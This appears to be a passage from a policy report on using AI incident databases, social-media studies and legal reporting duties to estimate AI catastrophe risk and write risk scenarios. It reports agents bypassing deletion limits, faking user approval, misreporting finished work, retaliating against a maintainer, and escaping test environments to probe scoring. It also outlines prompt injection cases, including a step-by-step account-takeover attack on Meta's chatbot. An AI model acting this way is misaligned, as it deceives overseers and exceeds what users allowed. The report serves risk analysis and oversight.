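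The Space Shuttle had a record of 24 successful flights before Challenger broke up on the 25th, as Big Think notes. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The successful flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3, which is very little support for a claim that the risk was a thousand times lower.

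### Small events as warnings of large ones

If catastrophes are too rare to count, an alternative is to count smaller events and infer the risk of large ones from them. Workplace safety has a well-known version. In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed, based on more than 75,000 accident reports, that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. In 1966 Frank Bird estimated from 1.7 million reports that for every serious injury there are 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with damage and 600 near misses. Safety managers often draw these ratios as a pyramid, and many have concluded that fewer accidents at the bottom will mean fewer at the top.

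Critics object that the ratios vary greatly with the type of work. One investigation of confined spaces, such as tanks and tunnels, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Nobody can recheck Heinrich's figures because his files are lost. Anderson and Denkl argued in 2010 that his ratio held only for large datasets covering a wide range of activities. They found that minor accidents in the oil and gas industry had fallen considerably while progress on reducing deaths had stalled, and they blamed companies' focus on minor accidents. This is plausible, since some measures that prevent minor accidents, such as handrails on stairs, do nothing to prevent explosions.

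A fixed ratio would be even less reliable for AI. A thousand more deepfake scams would raise the total number of AI incidents without making an engineered pandemic more likely.

Small events are much better evidence about large ones when both have the same mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give asteroid impacts as an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can estimate how often very large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this is possible because an impact is a purely physical event. AI risk also depends on technological progress and on how people govern the technology, and no comparable law connects small AI accidents to large ones.

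A shared mechanism can still be informative without such a law. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the system, and there was no good reason to expect it to stop at a third next time. Engineers could not calculate the probability of an accident from the erosion, but they could tell that a specific barrier was weaker than its design assumed.

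Some of the 2026 cases involving AI agents are precursors in this sense. An agent that leaves its testing environment has taken a step that a serious loss of control might require. The later steps, such as staying active while people try to shut it down, may be far harder. Suppose there are 10 escapes a year. If one escape in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe, the annual risk is about 1%, but if only one in 100,000 would, it is 0.01%. Counting escapes helps estimate how often they happen, but hardly helps estimate how likely each one is to lead to catastrophe. Even if people contained all of the first 10 escapes, the 95% upper bound on the chance that they would fail to contain the next one is 26%.

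Looking for precursors also helps only if a catastrophe would have them. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would give people time to notice the signs. But Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that dams, bridges and power plants often work normally for a long time before a sudden disaster, and that this good record can make engineers careless.

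If precursors are likely, better detection makes an empty record much more informative. Suppose the chance of at least one precursor is 0.9 under high risk and 0.1 under low risk. With perfect detection, an empty record multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.11, a far larger change than the 0.71 for a missing catastrophe. If a precursor has only a 0.2 chance of being recorded, the factor is 0.84. This is a good argument for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which Esmer and Ozel (2026) propose in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*.

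### Observed harm and unprecedented risk

Policymakers disagree about how to act on so little data. Casper and colleagues describe a group of politicians, investors and researchers who want strong evidence before governments adopt strict rules. When California considered a bill on advanced AI in 2024, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

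People can hold this view without believing that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. But they argue that a democratic government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden, such as developers who rely on openly released models, and that it cannot do so with a guessed probability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. Good track records do not show whom to believe, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, under one common scoring rule, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives any event a probability below 1%. If policymakers accepted such estimates, they would have no principled way to dismiss other frightening scenarios.

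The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* makes a much weaker argument by comparing fears about AI with failed predictions of the end of the world, such as the one based on the Mayan calendar. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failed ones whatever the true risk.

Opponents of a high evidence threshold reply that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would cause without watching one explode. It also gives an example from the early internet. In 1976 researchers counted 339 computer crimes from a single year and warned that existing operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program, infected 5–10% of all connected machines within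 a day. It would have been hard to predict this new kind of event from the number of earlier crimes, but an analysis of the underlying weakness could show that something like it was possible.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get the proof, because companies control much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what looks bad. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman defends forecasts in particular, because probabilities make people accountable for what they predict and can complement scenarios and other qualitative work.

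Incident databases cannot provide a credible probability for an event without precedent, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. For the same reason, a database with no recorded catastrophe cannot show that the probability is low, which supports the other side. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should bear the burden of proof, and it matters less for measures that would do little harm if the fear turned out to be unfounded. A ban on releasing a type of model needs a strong justification because many people would lose by it if the fear were unfounded. Keeping logs and reporting incidents would do far less harm and would produce some of the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also support incident reporting, so there is more agreement than the debate suggests.

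Under the Code's precautionary recital (Samwald et al.), an empty database is no reason to leave a risk off the list, which is closer to the second camp's view. The recital does not specify how strict the safeguards must be, and another recital requires effort in proportion to the risk.

The Code also lets a provider find a risk unacceptable before anyone has been hurt. For each of the four specified risks, providers define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also add a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code still calls for an estimate of probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor would consider unjustifiable for an unprecedented event, but it accepts a verbal one such as "unlikely".

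In the Model Report, providers describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of those reasons is that no catastrophe has happened so far, the conditions should include the release of a substantially more capable model.

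## Records from sources other than the news

Journalists never learn of many events that might warn of a catastrophe, though a user, a company or a regulator may know about them. Social media posts, reports required by law and developers' own disclosures cover some of these events. Anyone can read the posts, but the public has so far seen almost nothing of what companies report under the law.

### Searching X for signs of scheming

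The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked to people who use AI every day for evidence of scheming by AI systems. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that a system's developer or user does not want. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the tests were artificial or even encouraged it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

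Users often post screenshots of, or links to, strange conversations with AI. The researchers collected such posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four steps.

| Step | Method | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or shock, and include an image or a link to a conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
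| Pre-screening | A cheap language model removes clearly irrelevant posts and keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stay in | 895 posts |
| Merging | Software groups posts about the same event, with manual checks of 14 widely shared cases | 698 incidents |

To score 5, a post needs a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence, and misaligned or covert behaviour must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence can still be partial and the behaviour minor. The study calls the 698 incidents "scheming-related" because many meet only half of the definition of scheming. For example, an agent that openly ignores an instruction counts even though it hides nothing.

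Many of the incidents involved coding agents. Some got around a restriction on deleting files, some invented their user's approval, and others claimed to have finished work they had not done. Most of the harm was small or reversible because the agents worked mainly with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. The researchers found no catastrophic case, and no incident scored 9. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

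One of the study's examples closely matches the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. The study finished collecting data in mid-March, a few weeks after that event, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID) took almost four months to create a record of it. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AIID captured only a small fraction of the incidents they found, which tend to be technical and seldom cause the kind of harm that makes news.

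### What the fivefold rise measures

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the pre-screening grew 1.7-fold, so incidents per 10,000 of these posts rose from about 21 to 60. Negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold. Greater attention to the subject therefore probably explains only part of the rise in incidents.

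This comparison roughly corrects for changes in attention but not for growth in use. Coding agents spread quickly during those months, and OpenClaw, the software that Yue used, only came out in November 2025. Greater use alone could therefore explain much of the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and also mention more capable models and changes in what users report as possible explanations. The rise is statistically significant (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²), so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test does not distinguish between the others.

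The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. Both figures are much higher than the 0.31 between MIT's two reviewers on the severity of harm. However, the researchers chose the posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant posts, and such a wide spread tends to raise kappa.

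A test of 52 posts is also too small to measure a low false-alarm rate, and even a low rate matters because nearly all of the 183,420 posts were irrelevant. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms.

The posts are a skewed sample. X has many users who work in technology, and employees may not be allowed to share what happens at work. Screenshots can be faked, although links to a conversation on the provider's own site are more reliable. Scheming is often hard to distinguish from a failure to understand or remember an instruction. The most worrying cases are probably the most likely to be missing, because users can only post about deception after they discover it.

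### The Loss of Control Observatory

The centre has continued this work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by 9 August, according to Sina's Chinese report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), which covers the same release, gives more than 1,600 for the year so far. Sina's headline also assigns the whole total to 2026, but its text gives no starting date, so some of the cases may be from 2025.

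The increase looks much smaller over a longer period. Sina reports an average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, only about 8% above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The increase in July looked dramatic mainly because June was quiet, with about five incidents a day. The attack on Hugging Face also became public in July and may have made users more alert to such behaviour.

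Eastern Eye notes that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Most cases caused no significant harm, but the observatory classifies a growing share as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. A provider could use these records to learn how agents misbehave in ordinary work. The AIID's agent records come mostly from tests and hardly cover such behavior. The observatory's records are less useful for learning about settings such as hospitals or schools.

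The OECD's monitor (AIM) turned the news about the July figures into a single record, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Most of the incidents did little damage, but the software's explanation for the label mentions injury to people through cyberattacks, and the harm labels include psychological harm.

### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws can require a company to report events it would prefer to keep quiet, but only those that fit the legal definition. The table compares the main rules in the EU and the United States.

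| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and, in some cases, deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | National authorities |
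| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

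Since 2023, China has also required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, as Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into four deadlines for the first report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
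- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The first report can be brief. Providers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Wei and Heim recommend phased reporting like this for severe incidents because authorities learn of the incident early while the provider still has time to investigate.

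Even two days may be too long in an emergency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that authorities might need information within hours or minutes, for example to decide whether to have a model shut down. The reporting period also starts only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. In 2026 OpenAI took months to discover some of its incidents, so even a shorter deadline would not have required it to report them during that time.

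Reports under Article 73 will probably remain rare for now, because the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

### Events that fall outside the definitions

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether even the Hugging Face attack had to be reported in the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required OpenAI to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack had to be reported but future incidents may not have to be.

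The Act's wording makes this kind of dispute likely. It defines a serious incident by certain kinds of harm, so a break-in by an AI agent qualifies only if someone shows that it seriously damaged property, disrupted critical infrastructure or breached a law such as the one on data protection. The Code's five-day deadline explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the legal definition.

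SB 53 is narrower in some respects. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. As far as anyone knows, the summer's escapes injured nobody, so a developer could argue that most of them did not qualify.

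Narrow definitions have caused problems in other fields. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, perhaps because companies improved their security once they could no longer hide such cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues for a broader system for AI, because adverse event reporting can reveal new risks without requiring regulators to specify the harms in advance.

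The duties also fall mainly on the largest developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers AI agents and openly available models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a model running on local computers could power a self-spreading program that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. If criminals did this with an open model, its developer would probably have no logs and might never learn of the incident.

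### What authorities have published

As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have published a summary of the reports it has received under these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's law also provides for annual reports, but its reporting duty has not begun.

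In the EU, some reports are known to exist, but their contents are not public. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by their systems. According to Uuk, the AI Office also gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments, including incidents, on 16 November. The forum's members may therefore know more about incidents than a provider that relies on public databases.

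Much of the AI Office's information may never be published. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and hold its formal powers in reserve. After the summer's incidents, it sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The answers would help other providers write scenarios, but they contain trade secrets and details that attackers could use. An anonymised summary of causes and failed safeguards would avoid most of that risk.

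According to JURIST, the Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations. These could reveal cases that a company failed to notice or chose not to report.

A structured form would make official records much more useful than news articles. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template with fields for the model's name and version, how people were using it, its level of autonomy, its connections to other tools, its safeguards and the suspected causes. These fields cover most of what is missing from the AIID's record of the deleted emails. An asterisk apparently marks the name and version as required, which they are not in the OECD's common framework.

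### Developers' threat reports and disclosures

The two main kinds of account that developers publish are threat reports, which describe how outsiders misused a model, and incident disclosures, which describe what the developer's own systems did wrong.

Threat reports are the best public source on misuse that failed or that victims never noticed. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had bypassed its safeguards. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance, and the development of conventional and biological weapons. AIM's two September records that mention work on weapons probably came from news coverage of this report.

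A provider can use an AI company's threat report to learn which safeguards people get around and what they then ask for. But the company decides which cases to include, how much detail to give and how to describe the model's contribution. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, especially about weapons, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a case was a serious attempt or an amateur's idle questions. Threat reports also tend to omit the number of users or conversations examined, so readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse. And a company sees only misuse of its own models, so a group that tries three companies' chatbots may appear in one report, in three or in none.

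Incident disclosures are even more selective. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. The two companies had publicly described only a few. Many of the others may be trivial, but outsiders do not know how the companies chose which to publish.

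The companies also choose when to disclose. Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). One disclosure puts pressure on other companies to search their logs, so cases tend to become public in clusters. In August, IST still treated standards for monitoring and disclosure as an open question for policymakers and developers.

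Outside evaluators can correct a developer's first account. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, wrote in its summary of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had reported its models reached the internet to steal test solutions. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. It could reach this conclusion because it had access to OpenAI's transcripts. The difference matters for a risk scenario because moving the answers elsewhere might stop a theft, but it would do little to stop agents that investigate how people evaluate them.

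### Who reports to whom, and with what protection

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The table uses some of these dimensions to compare sources of AI incident data with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary American programme that is widely considered a model.

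| Source | Who reports | What | To whom | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | Harm and near harm | The public | Contributors can stay anonymous |
| Posts on X | Users, mostly software developers | Unexpected behaviour, often without serious harm | The public | The researchers remove usernames, but the original post stays public |
| EU serious incident reports | Model providers | Serious incidents | A regulator that can fine them | Confidentiality |
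| Developers' disclosures | The developer | Cases it selects | The public | Control over content and timing |
| ASRS | Pilots and other aviation staff | Hazards and near misses | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | NASA removes identities, and regulators can seldom use the reports for enforcement |

None of the AI sources offers the combination that made the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) successful. The ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, partly because pilots can admit a mistake without much fear of punishment. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable, and they find that few systems do both well. The AI Office's role is mainly to hold companies accountable. A provider that volunteers a near miss gives evidence to the body that can fine it, so it has a reason to report only what the law requires. California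 partly separates the two roles because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law.

The Code's reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents, which leaves a gap for near misses. Near misses are usually far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

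Copying the ASRS might not work for AI. American railways tried a similar programme, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because the developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. A mandatory system for serious incidents, with a separate and protected channel for near misses, seems more realistic than relying on voluntary reporting alone.

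Complaints to companies are another large source that outsiders cannot see. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, firms that build products on a model will hear about many failures before the model's developer does. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel for users to report harm.

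More sources would also help analysts estimate how many incidents the databases miss. In American aviation, at least ten reporting systems besides the main one record collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and researchers estimate that together they capture 91% of such collisions. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI incidents. Comparing the AIID with the observatory's list would give a better capture-recapture estimate than comparing it with AIM, because the observatory's list does not start from news articles. The AIID and the observatory's list are still not independent, since journalists often find stories on X. They also count different things, so an analyst would first have to restrict both to one kind of event, such as an agent deleting a user's data.

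## Using incident records to list risks and write scenarios

A provider can use incident records to list a risk or write a scenario even if the records are incomplete or biased. Three studies suggest that these records include many harms that developers overlook or describe only vaguely, though none looked specifically at frontier models.

### Risks that model cards leave out

Developers on Hugging Face describe a model, its uses and its limitations in a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 of these cards from July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because developers had left the template's default text in place. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining cards. Removing duplicates left 2,863 different risks.

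They compared all the mentions with 967 risks MIT had collected from research and industry frameworks, and with 869 AIID incidents. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, 27% of incidents) and system failures (37% of mentions, 24% of incidents). The table shows the other five domains of MIT's taxonomy.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | AIID incidents |
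|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap between the harms developers anticipate and the incidents recorded is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest that developers have trouble foreseeing harms that depend on how people behave.

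The percentages measure emphasis, so they don't prove that developers missed anything. A developer who names fraud once in a list of 25 risks has not overlooked it, even though fraud is only 4% of the list. The wording of the cards is better evidence of a gap. One risk in the catalogue, for a text-to-video model, reads only "outputs realistic faces". An AIID record of deepfake videos that cost immigrants in Canada thousands of dollars is much more useful, because it shows who might exploit realistic faces and how.

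The comparison also reflects the AIID's bias against slow harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks in researchers' frameworks but only 4% of incidents. A provider that replaced its literature review with a database search would miss many of these harms.

These results provide little evidence about the risk lists that frontier developers keep. Hugging Face hosts openly shared models, many adapted from other models, while the developers of closed models such as Claude describe risks in separate documents. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and the comparison counts every copy, so a few popular texts may have a large influence on the figures.

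### Risks that companies do not disclose to investors

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these disclosures with what later went wrong. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor (AIM), along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into MIT's 24 types of risk. The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

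In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 33% of system failures, but for 98% of what the study calls social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power. Some of these harms resemble the risks to society as a whole that the Code asks providers to consider.

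Many statements in the disclosed half are vague. In a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both times, Claude classified 43 as matching only a general passage, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

Companies also seldom seem to disclose new types of risk because of their own incidents. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies began writing about AI risks at about the same time.

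An omission from a filing does not show that the company was unaware of the risk. Filings are written for investors, so a harm to outsiders that costs the company little may appear only on an internal list. The study also leaves out private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. It covers companies such as Tesla, with its driver-assistance systems, and Amazon, with its warehouse robots. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, partly because many records of scams name no company.

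### Harm to children and the limits of model tests

Incident records can also point to risks that developers' tests are unlikely to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. Two researchers independently classified the incidents and chose one main failure for each. They attributed 779 (59%) to how people or institutions deployed and governed a system; 297 (22%) to misuse; 196 (15%) to technical failures, including those of the model itself; and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data.

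In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector made an ordinary mistake, and the harm came from sending armed police before a person had checked the image. In another case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Such conversations can be dangerous even if no single message breaks a rule, so a test that judges one answer at a time could miss the danger.

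The study's data do not fully support its title, because the researchers did not run any benchmarks or check whether the systems had passed any. The 15% share also probably understates the role of technology, because when several things went wrong, the researchers recorded only the failure closest to the harm. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, for example, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photos of girls in their school into nude images. The researchers classified this as malicious use, although the app also contributed by processing the photos. The two researchers' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions.

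The study doesn't record who made each system, so readers can't tell how many cases involved a frontier model. A provider can still use it to find risks that arise from months of use or from a customer's decisions, and then ask whether its own model could contribute to them.

### From a record to a scenario in ten steps

All three studies deal with categories, and a category such as "fraud" is too broad to test. An analyst who wants something testable has to follow individual cases. The Code prescribes no procedure for this, but the following steps would produce a result that someone else could check:

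1. Frame a question that specifies who or what is at risk, from which use of AI, through what kind of event, and over what period.
2. Search several databases with the same question.
3. Merge records of the same event.
4. Read the original documents, especially official notices and companies' own accounts.
5. Write down the causal chain from the first action to the harm.
6. Match the parts of the chain to the sources of risk in the Code.
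7. Compare the risk with the definition of systemic risk.
8. Write a scenario and mark which parts are assumptions.
9. Choose an evaluation that tests the most important assumptions.
10. Record what the search could not have found.

For the first step, Mengesha and colleagues provide a template with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. They also suggest broadening a question if it returns few full matches but many partial ones with the same mechanism. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help may mostly return cases where the person was an adult, or was a teenager who survived.

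*Incident 1510* in the AI Incident Database illustrates the rest of the procedure. Hackers reportedly used Meta's AI support chatbot to take over prominent Instagram accounts. The targets included the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force.

### Finding the records and checking the facts

A suitable question would be how many online accounts attackers take over each year through an AI support agent, out of all those the agent can help recover. An analyst who only wants to write a scenario can skip the number and focus on how the attacks work.

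The search should also cover incidents other than account takeovers. Atherton put Incident 1510 in a group of 11 records on agents and cybersecurity. In two others from that group, as in Incident 1510, an outsider tried to make an AI system act against the interests of the people it served. In Incident 1556, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In Incident 1497, someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.

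Analysts need to avoid double-counting victims as well as records. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, lists 37 affected users in that state, while a similar notice to Maine lists 30 there and 20,225 in total. The total already includes the state figures, so an analyst should not add them to it.

The original documents also show that the incident began more than six weeks before the date in the AIID. The AIID gives 31 May 2026, when Meta discovered the problem, but according to Gizmodo, Meta's filing in Maine puts the start at 17 April. The total of 20,225 accounts may also be too high. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted accounts that had no second login check and that somebody had probably entered after a password reset through the tool. In some cases, that may have been the real owner.

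The cause is harder to establish. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, relied on the hackers' own claims. Krebs on Security (2026) described their video of the attack, which had these steps:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a connection's origin, to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. The attacker requested a password reset and chose to chat with the AI assistant.
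3. The attacker told the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. The attacker used the code to set a new password.

Meta blamed a bug and said the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended" (Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*), although the incident sounds like a chatbot that was too easy to persuade. According to The Decoder, the recovery tool sent password reset links to email addresses that nobody had verified. Both explanations could be true, since the chatbot may have passed on a request that looked normal while the software behind it failed to check whether the address belonged to the account's owner. Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary software, but its explanation fits the simplicity of the attack.

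Meta had already warned investors about this type of risk in its annual report of January 2026, which mentioned "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection means giving an AI system hidden or deceptive instructions. *Whose Risks Count?* therefore classifies the incident's risk type as previously disclosed. The study compares that report with Meta's next filing, of 30 April, and finds no change specific to the incident. But Meta says it discovered the attack a month after that filing, so the filing couldn't have reflected any lessons from it. The case also shows that a general entry on a risk list provides little protection. A scenario about a support agent that can reset passwords would have given Meta's engineers something specific to check.

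### Whether the risk is systemic

The next step is to match Incident 1510 to the Code's sources of risk. The relevant capability was using a tool to change an account. A possible propensity was going along with requests without checking whether the person had the right to make them. The conditions of use probably mattered most. The agent could start account recovery, the software apparently did not verify the new address, and many account owners had no second login check. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said the method failed on accounts with such a check.

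Of the three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, Incident 1510 best fits the potential to spread at scale. Instructions for the attack circulated on the messaging service Telegram, and anyone who read them could repeat it. The impact was modest because the roughly 20,000 affected accounts are a tiny share of Instagram's users and Meta secured them. The US notices do not show how many victims were in the EU.

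On the recorded facts, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A chatbot far less capable than frontier models can hold a short conversation about a lost password and call a reset tool. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would have been just as easy to exploit, and a human support worker might have been too. A more capable model might even be safer, because it could detect a suspicious request.

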